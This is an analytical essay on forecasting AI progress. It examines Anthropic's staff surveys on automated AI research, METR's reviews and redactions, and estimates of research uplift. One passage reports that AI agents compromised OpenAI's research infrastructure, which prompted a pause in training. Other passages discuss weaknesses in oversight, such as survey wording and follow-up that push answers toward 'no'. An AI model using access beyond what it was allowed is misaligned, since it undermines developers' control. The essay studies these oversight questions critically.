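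The agents still needed a lot of help. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Agents also did very little high-level planning. This fits OpenAI's definition, which requires only work "under human direction", but a manager who expected a human intern to work alone for a few days might say the goal hadn't been met.

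By OpenAI's own assessment, Altman's forecast came true on time. But the company set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and announced the result, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than a correct forecast that outsiders could score. The company could also work to make the forecast come true, just as managers can cut spending to reach an earnings forecast. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

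The leaders' larger claim was that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029, most of which have not passed yet. If that claim is right, most of LEAP's experts will have been wrong by decades.

More of these forecasts were too low than too high. The forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld, company revenue, the time horizon in 2026 and a Millennium Prize solution by 2030 were too low. Those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern were too high, as were Greenblatt's expectations for 2025 and the benchmark-based estimates of real work. The sample isn't representative, because people are more likely to write about forecasts that surprised them. It also can't show whether insiders forecast better than outsiders, because the OpenAI intern forecast is the only one from an AI company.

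### Why accuracy about capability is not accuracy about risk

A forecast of catastrophe depends on what AI will be able to do and what would happen as a result. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030, but one thinks this would have a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe and the other thinks 30%. Their overall estimates are 0.9% and 27%. If AI does automate research by 2030, both will get the same high score for their capability forecasts, but they will still disagree about the risk by a factor of 30.

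An employee's private information mostly helps with the first part, because she may know how well an unreleased model performs. The second part also depends on whether safeguards hold, what criminals try and how governments respond, and she has less of an advantage on those questions.

The capability that matters for a risk can be harder to forecast than a benchmark score. Epoch AI's forecasters doubted that AI would give non-experts meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons, but by OpenAI's standard it did. Epoch AI also mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated this kind of help. But AI was still weak at some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

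Forecasters could build a more relevant track record by predicting smaller safety failures. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of its training for two weeks. A survey could ask employees and outsiders how many such incidents a company will report in the next year. Their answers would test judgements about control and safeguards that benchmark scores don't measure, though they would still not reveal the chance of a catastrophe.

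## Anthropic's staff surveys on automated AI research

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing, or greatly speeding up, the research that produces better AI. Employees of an AI company should be unusually good judges of it because they do this research themselves. Anthropic has surveyed its staff about it since late 2025, and outsiders know enough about the survey questions to see how those questions could have affected the answers.

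### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic turned to staff surveys when its tests were no longer hard enough. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a score below 0.6 on a set of small research tasks would have ruled out the model's ability to replace a junior researcher. The model scored 0.604. In another test, it made a piece of code run 252 times as fast, while Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about eight hours to make the code 200 times as fast.

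Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6, using an experimental scaffold, made the same code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. Opus 4.6 still fell short on a few tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but Anthropic decided to stop using this set of tests.

For the Opus 4.5 survey, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. Anthropic would rule out that the model had reached the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's job and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold.

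Under that rule, Anthropic could have concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold even if eight of the 18 had said yes, though eight informed employees saying yes would be a strong warning. None of the 18 thought the model had crossed it, but two called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the panel, surveying 16 technical staff and deliberately including people in infrastructure and maintenance roles, because heavy users might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged a drawback, which is that people need a lot of experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it. This time the company set no numerical rule and said only that if a model had crossed the threshold, it would expect many staff across most or all parts of the company to say so.

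### How the threshold changed

Both surveys were about whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. By April 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it was using a different threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, as Ryan Greenblatt noted in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic revised its policy again in July, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the two conditions in that version.

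| Date | What a model or the company's progress must reach |
|---|---|
| November 2025 and February 2026 | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works only remotely |
| April 2026 | AI causes a sustained doubling of the overall pace of Anthropic's AI progress |
| July 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI doing the research, not more computing power or other inputs |

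The July version requires less proof than the April one. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the doubling if it expects one, and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

The change also covers a danger that the older threshold missed. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. Progress could then speed up enormously without AI fully automating the research.

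A staff survey is less direct evidence about whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress than about whether a model could replace junior staff. An employee can picture a junior colleague and consider whether the model could do that person's job, but she can't observe the whole company's progress, and she may not have worked there before AI began to contribute.

Crossing the older threshold would have required a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had, and a published argument that Anthropic had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had already promised a report of this kind for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Employees therefore had less commercial reason to answer no than if a yes would have delayed the release for months.

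### The Claude Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic asked the 16 participants whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their field. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had done very little for their own productivity. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 of 16.

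That total was wrong, because one of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called this a significant issue in its original review. More accurately, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report, the company's published argument about how much risk its models pose.

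Contradictory answers are a good reason to ask people again, but Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. The follow-up could therefore lower the number of yes answers but not raise it. Suppose 4 of 16 employees really think replacement is likely and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misread the question and give the wrong answer.

| | Employees counted as answering "likely" |
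|---|---|
| Real opinions | 4 |
| First answers | 6 |
| After a follow-up with only those who said "likely" | 3 |
| After a follow-up with everyone | 4 |

In this example, the selective follow-up brings the estimate closer to the truth but turns an overestimate into an underestimate. A company that mainly wants to avoid missing a dangerous model might prefer the first answers.

### What "less than 50%" leaves open

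The lowest answer that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 would choose it whether they all thought the chance was 1% or all thought it was 49%. If a company released four such models and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would cross the threshold would be 4% if each had a 1% chance and 93% if each had a 49% chance.

Taking the spread of opinions into account can narrow this range a little. If employees' probabilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and 5 of 16 are above 50%, as the first answers suggested, the average should be about 43%. In that case, the chance that all 16 would be below 50% is only about 1 in 400, so if all 16 really did think it unlikely, that would suggest a much lower average. A reader who trusts the follow-up should infer a lower risk than one who trusts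 the first answers, but neither can tell whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

Sixteen people are also too few to represent a large technical staff precisely. Even if they had been a random sample and all had said no, as many as 17% of their colleagues might have said yes (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If the five initial yes answers were sincere, the 95% confidence interval is 11% to 59%.

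### METR's review

METR's May 2026 review also criticized how Anthropic presented the survey to its staff. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the fourth of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are numbered sets of safeguards. Anthropic told employees at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out, and put the most important question in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do.

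METR rated the wording, the small sample and the selective follow-up as minor issues. It was more concerned about the "<50%" option and calibration. It particularly doubted that employees could estimate the upper limit of what a model they had barely used might do with better scaffolding. It also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research.

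METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees it contacted, though METR saw only summaries of those conversations. METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and either adding a lowest option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking measures that might change before employees' impressions do, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

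Despite these criticisms, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Its agreement relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

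Those months of use came after Anthropic had decided to release the model, so METR's agreement doesn't show that the survey was good enough evidence for that decision. The correct answer also doesn't show that the survey was unbiased, because a survey whose wording always pushes people towards no will be right about every model below the threshold and wrong about the first one above it.

METR was not fully independent in this review, since Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. METR said it wanted future agreements to let a company redact sensitive information but not block a whole review.

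### A fourfold gain in productivity

Anthropic also asked employees about uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a person's output. The median answer was 2 (which Anthropic reported as a 100% increase) in both the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 surveys. The mean fell from 3.2 to 2.5, probably because the second survey included fewer heavy users. Answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3 to 8.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported an employee uplift of 4, based on a Slack poll of 130 people. The company said it took this figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model. But it estimated that employees' uplift would have to be roughly ten times higher, or about 40, to double the overall pace of progress.

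Greenblatt objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the 4 meant. Taken at face value, it means that Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI tools or with no AI and every technical employee working four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. He calls this "serial labor acceleration". He thought a factor of 4 very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the real factor was about 1.55. If he came to believe it was 4, his median estimate of the time until AI could automate coding would fall from four years to about 1.3.

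Both numbers could describe the same employee. Suppose that in a 40-hour week she uses AI to finish important work that would have taken her 50 hours without it. She also has AI make charts and small tools that would have taken her another 110 hours but are worth only a tenth as much per hour. She would not have made them without AI.

- This week's work would have taken 160 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say that AI made her 160/40 = 4 times as fast.
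- The work was worth as much as 50 + 11 = 61 hours of important work, so AI made her about 1.5 times as productive.

Some work at Anthropic is of this kind. In a separate project that included a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed minor annoyances that people said they would usually have put off.

Other definitions give different numbers. A company might estimate how many extra employees it would need to match its current output without AI, but Greenblatt considers quadrupling the staff much less useful than making everyone four times as fast. Counting the share of work that AI does can also mislead. If AI writes 90% of the code, the company isn't necessarily working ten times as fast, because people still have to plan and check the work.

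### From faster workers to faster progress

Greenblatt estimated how much a fourfold serial labour acceleration would speed up AI progress, assuming that the company's computing power stayed the same.

1. Researchers need computers to run experiments as well as time to think. Greenblatt assumes that progress in algorithms is proportional to *labour*^0.55 × *compute*^0.45. Making labour four times as fast therefore multiplies this progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.14.
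2. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to using more computing power to train models. Faster researchers speed up only the first part, so overall progress is ⅔ × 2.14 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast.

By the same formula, a doubling requires a labour acceleration of about 5.3. Under a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it requires about 8. Both figures are far below 40. Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic might have an unpublished model of AI progress that gives much less worrying results, or might believe that the staff poll mostly measured general impressions, so that 40 on the poll could correspond to a much smaller real acceleration.

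His result depends heavily on the exponent for labour, which he admits is uncertain. A fourfold acceleration would make progress only 1.34 times as fast if the exponent were 0.3, but 2.09 times as fast, which is past the threshold, if it were 0.7.

Greenblatt also criticized Anthropic's argument that any AI speedup of the work that led to Mythos Preview would implicate the earlier models that had helped with the work, not Mythos Preview itself. He thought this was backwards, since a more capable model should accelerate research more than its predecessors did. He considered this a smaller problem than the lack of detail about the poll.

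### An estimate from merged code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate uplift without relying on employees' opinions. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software as in 2021 to 2024.

Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that their output was proportional to *code*^0.5 × *other work*^0.5. If AI multiplies code by 8 and leaves the other work unchanged, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Changing how easily extra code could substitute for other work barely affected this factor. The factor fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 when he assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

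This method avoids the bias of self-reports, but it's unclear how much a line of code is worth. AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same thing. Using a rough figure from METR's early-2025 developer trial, Kwa calculated that this could reduce the uplift to about 2. Researchers might also write code of little value because AI makes it easy or fun. On the other hand, he assumed that AI helped only with code, which would make the estimate too low.

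Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and he thought the true figure was probably above 2. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed.

Kwa used only the first step of Greenblatt's formula, which leaves out the share of progress that comes from training models with more computing power. He converted an uplift of 2.83 into research progress 1.77 times as fast, a figure that is close to Greenblatt's 1.75 but not directly comparable with it. He therefore thought an uplift of about 3.5 would be enough for a doubling, while Greenblatt's figure was 5.3. The table applies both of Greenblatt's steps to all the estimates.

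| | Labour uplift | Speed of progress in algorithms | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Kwa's estimate if all the new code is as useful as the old | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Anthropic's poll, if it measured labour acceleration | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| Needed for overall progress to double | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

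None of these estimates reaches a doubling, but they differ on how close Anthropic was to one. Kwa's estimates are for a slightly later period than Greenblatt's, so some of the difference between them could be due to real progress.

### Asking about value instead of speed

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, between February and April 2026. It asked one question about how much faster AI made their work and three about how much more valuable it made their output. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how the question was worded.

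People gave noticeably different answers to two value questions that METR had meant to be equivalent. The highest answers also looked doubtful. Seven people gave a factor of at least 10 on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

These results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Many also did different work from researchers at a leading AI company.

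METR's own employees reported the lowest gains in value, perhaps because they knew that developers in METR's earlier trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, and so lowered their own estimates to avoid the same mistake. METR weakly favored this explanation, but its staff may also have overcorrected or had jobs where AI was less useful.

METR advised AI companies to ask about value, to define it carefully, and to ask managers or productivity researchers before individual employees. A manager can compare what a team produces with what the company needs, and doesn't have to estimate how long her own tasks would have taken without AI. But managers can have a larger stake in the answer. NASA managers estimated a far lower risk of engine failure than the engineers who reported to them did.

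Greenblatt would rather survey employees who are interested in forecasting and understand the definitions of uplift, even if they don't represent the whole staff. Ideally, an outside organization would question them. His impression was that the Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail put serial labour acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4.

### The latest system cards

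Anthropic continued to judge that its models were below the threshold through the summer and early autumn of 2026. It described Claude Fable 5.1 as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and said that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, Anthropic judged that the model was far from substituting for the company's researchers and said that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI.

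Cotra reports that six weeks later the company was much less reassuring, saying in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Research may have sped up in those weeks, but the two documents also had different purposes. A company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose anything that could soon affect its business, and investors may see very fast research as good news.

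Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She based this on the public version of METR's latest report on Anthropic and had not seen the redacted evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

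The dispute continued in November with the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) titled his discussion of automated research "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's name for this kind of risk.

### Errors in opposite directions

An employee can overstate how much AI helps her and still understate how close the company is to the threshold. She may count work she would never have done without AI when she estimates her uplift, and she may realize from the survey's title that answering yes to the threshold question could have consequences for the company. She could then report a fourfold gain when the real gain is smaller, and choose "<50%" when the right answer is higher.

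The Opus 4.6 survey doesn't show how common this is. Some of the five employees who initially gave alarming answers about replacement had reported very little uplift, which is the reverse pattern. Their answers show that a person's view on one question is a poor predictor of their view on the other.

The company can make a similar pair of errors when it interprets the answers. Suppose, as Greenblatt guesses, that a poll result of 4 corresponds to a real labour acceleration of 1.55, and that progress doubles when the real figure reaches 5.3. If employees kept exaggerating by the same factor, they would report about 14 when progress doubled. If Anthropic waited for them to report 40, the real figure would be about 15, and overall progress would be more than three times as fast as without AI.

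This example shows the danger of correcting only one of the errors. If Anthropic adjusted its staff's answers for exaggeration but still waited for the adjusted figure to reach 40, it would recognize the doubling even later. The example doesn't predict when Anthropic would act, because the company doesn't rely on the poll alone.

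## An outside evaluator with inside access: METR at Anthropic

Besides staff polls, Anthropic has better evidence of its pace, including test scores for models it has never released. From August to October 2026, it showed METR much of this evidence. Readers can compare METR's findings with Anthropic's earlier public statements and with outsiders' expectations.

### The public and private versions of the August report

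Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers the period up to July 15. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before because models had become too capable for its best tests. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

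METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic sounded less sure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. (A leading indicator can show faster research before finished models show it in their test scores.)

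The public statement was consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than 2. It would also have been consistent with 1.2, much as "<50%" in the Opus 4.6 survey covered both 1% and 49%. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Both versions came from the same company and covered the same period, so the difference between them is unusually direct evidence of how a company presents its own estimates. The public version was more reassuring. But this is a single case, and a company that believes its estimate is probably too high might sincerely prefer the lower of the two descriptions.

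In its review of the automated research section, published on November 5, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold concerns the pace of progress, which could double well before any model could cause a catastrophe. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

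### Eleven weeks of access

On the same day, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR did it. From August 12 to October 29, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also showed them its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and its own forecasts of a future model's results.

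METR's staff didn't use the unreleased models and hadn't asked to. They worked from the company's records and its employees' accounts. The study could show that Anthropic had drawn the wrong conclusion from a test score, but it was less likely than the repeat readings in Gujarat to show that the measurement itself was wrong.

The records included the date on which each model became available to most employees. Outsiders normally date a model by its public release, which may come months later or never. With the internal dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the view that Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view. Brinsa reports more cautiously that the internal models made a lasting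 change look more plausible than a single jump.

### How METR estimated the pace

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

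The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if they had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the later pace would be 1.9 times the earlier one.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 as a multiple of the earlier pace |
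|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. To put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, a researcher has to assume how much harder the hard ones are. The larger the assumed gap, the larger the advance a model appears to have made when it starts to solve the hardest tasks. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right. At the low end, 1.1, there was hardly any acceleration.

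METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated what its models could do, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on a growing number of these benchmarks, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

Even the main analysis doesn't show whether Anthropic had reached a doubling. Treating the confidence interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2.

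METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, which includes a comparison with the company's fastest sustained progress without much help from AI. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's best earlier pace was 15% faster than the average METR used, the multiple falls from 1.9 to about 1.65. But AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, so progress without any AI might have been slower and the true multiple higher.

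### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Progress can speed up because a company hires more people or buys more computers. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

That 80% is a judgement and is much less certain than the benchmark trend. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR had further evidence on this question that is not public.

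If the pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. This could still count towards the threshold, because the policy requires only that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of a doubling.

Most of AI's help still depended on human involvement. METR reported that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without it, although researchers described "signs of life".

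### Why staff reported 12x when the company's pace was about 2x

In October, Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Staff voted by adding emoji to a message, and Slack normally shows who chose which emoji, so a poll of this kind lacks the anonymity of a Delphi round, and later voters can see earlier answers. A few very high answers can also raise an average considerably.

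Even a perfect poll would not have measured the company's pace. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and then runs on the company's computers for five. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast at programming, that step takes four hours (counting 24-hour days), and the whole experiment takes about 5.2 days instead of 7, which is only about 1.35 times as fast.

Cotra works backwards from the company's pace to estimate how much faster its researchers must be. The first two steps roughly reverse Greenblatt's calculation.

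1. If computing power for training grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
2. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and that computing power doesn't change, labour has to speed up by the square of the factor in step 1, so by about 4 to 9 times.
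3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Researchers therefore need more and more help just to keep up the new pace, and after several months the required speedup might be about 10.

Cotra stresses that this estimate is very uncertain but calls it surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported. The figure of 10, like Greenblatt's serial labour acceleration, means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, not that the company has ten times as many researchers.

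The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies Cotra's second step to three of METR's figures. It assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and, following Greenblatt, that about two thirds of normal progress comes from algorithms.

| Company's pace compared with before | Pace if only AI's share had happened | Required speedup in algorithms | Required speedup in labour, before easy ideas run out |
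|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 3.2 | 10 |

At METR's central estimate, staff may have overstated their speedup nearly threefold, or the shortage of easy ideas may explain most of the difference. An earlier poll gives some support to the first explanation. When staff reported a factor of 4 in April, Greenblatt guessed that the real figure was about 1.55. If they overstated it by the same proportion in October, their real speedup was about 4.7, close to the middle row. But Greenblatt had low confidence in his guess, and nobody has measured how quickly easy ideas run out at Anthropic. The polls and the figure for the company's pace can therefore both be roughly right, but neither confirms the other.

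### What outsiders had expected

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had published higher estimates of 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model.

METR's staff changed their minds after seeing Anthropic's internal data. If company employees expected fast progress only because optimists choose to work there, or because they own shares, seeing the same evidence should have made little difference to outsiders. This is the clearest case so far of private information, rather than selection or incentives, explaining why people inside an AI company gave a higher estimate than people outside it.

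METR's estimate does not prove that the insiders were right, because it is another judgement and not a known outcome. Anthropic supplied the data, and METR's staff spent eleven weeks talking to people who already believed that research was speeding up. The outsiders may also have been less wrong than they seem. If research was 1.4 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution was a factor of 1.32, barely above Greenblatt's range.

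Mowshowitz finds it odd that anyone was surprised, because people at the AI companies had been saying publicly for some time that progress was speeding up. But outsiders had good reason to discount this, since the companies were also trying to attract investors. Discounting claims from interested parties protects people from exaggeration, though it sometimes leads them to dismiss a true warning.

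Anthropic's staff had better data than outsiders but did not always interpret it well. In April, the company estimated that progress would double at an uplift of about 40. By October, employees were reporting an uplift of 12, and METR thought progress had already roughly doubled. If METR is right, Anthropic's estimate was more than three times too high, which made a doubling seem further off than it was. In that case Greenblatt, working from public information, was right to doubt how Anthropic converted uplift into progress, even though he expected too little acceleration.

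### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, and METR could disclose the redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of what might slow research down, and forecasts for future models.

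Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

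There is a real safety argument for the redactions, because if AI research is moving dangerously fast, publishing the methods that sped it up could increase the danger. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead over competitors would redact the same material, so a reader can't tell which motive mattered more. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

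The redactions limit what readers can check more than they limited what METR could conclude, because METR saw the evidence and kept control of its methods and findings. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Another evaluator with the same data might have reached a different figure.

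Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the study could not have happened otherwise. He wants Congress to obtain the full version and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

### METR's own stake

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, as Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This removes the most obvious conflict of interest that the Gujarat auditors had. But Anthropic still chose its evaluator, as the factories had, and METR can't do this kind of work unless companies give it access. METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

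Anthropic also gave METR free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and charge for use of their models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such a review can catch slanted arguments but may miss questions the person didn't think to ask.

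Anthropic also had some control over the scope of the work. It could refuse individual requests for data, and halfway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, so Anthropic could not have been trying to hide one, but the public still doesn't have the answer.

The terms had nevertheless improved within a few months. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, but METR signed off on the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication. They reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

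| METR's work, by month of publication | Evidence | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and 10 working days of access to the model | Review and edit it |
| October: risks from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact any part or veto publication |
| November: pace of research | Eleven weeks of access to internal data, with about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information |

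The evaluators with the most access also lost the most evidence to redaction. This is to be expected, because an evaluator who sees only a finished report has little confidential information to disclose.

Depending on a company for access would normally make an evaluator too lenient. METR's conclusions were less reassuring than Anthropic's public report, so this dependence did not stop METR from disagreeing. The dependence could still have softened the disagreement, and nobody can check this without a second evaluator that has the same data and doesn't rely on Anthropic for future access.

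It is also unclear which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster research. In September, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration supported his argument. But such evidence also brought the company closer to a threshold that called for new safeguards.

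### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic revised its account several times that autumn, mostly in the prospectus for its share offering. Zinner compared the versions.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| October 26, first filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2, first amendment | This had already happened in the past; the company "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
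| November 9, system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10, second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

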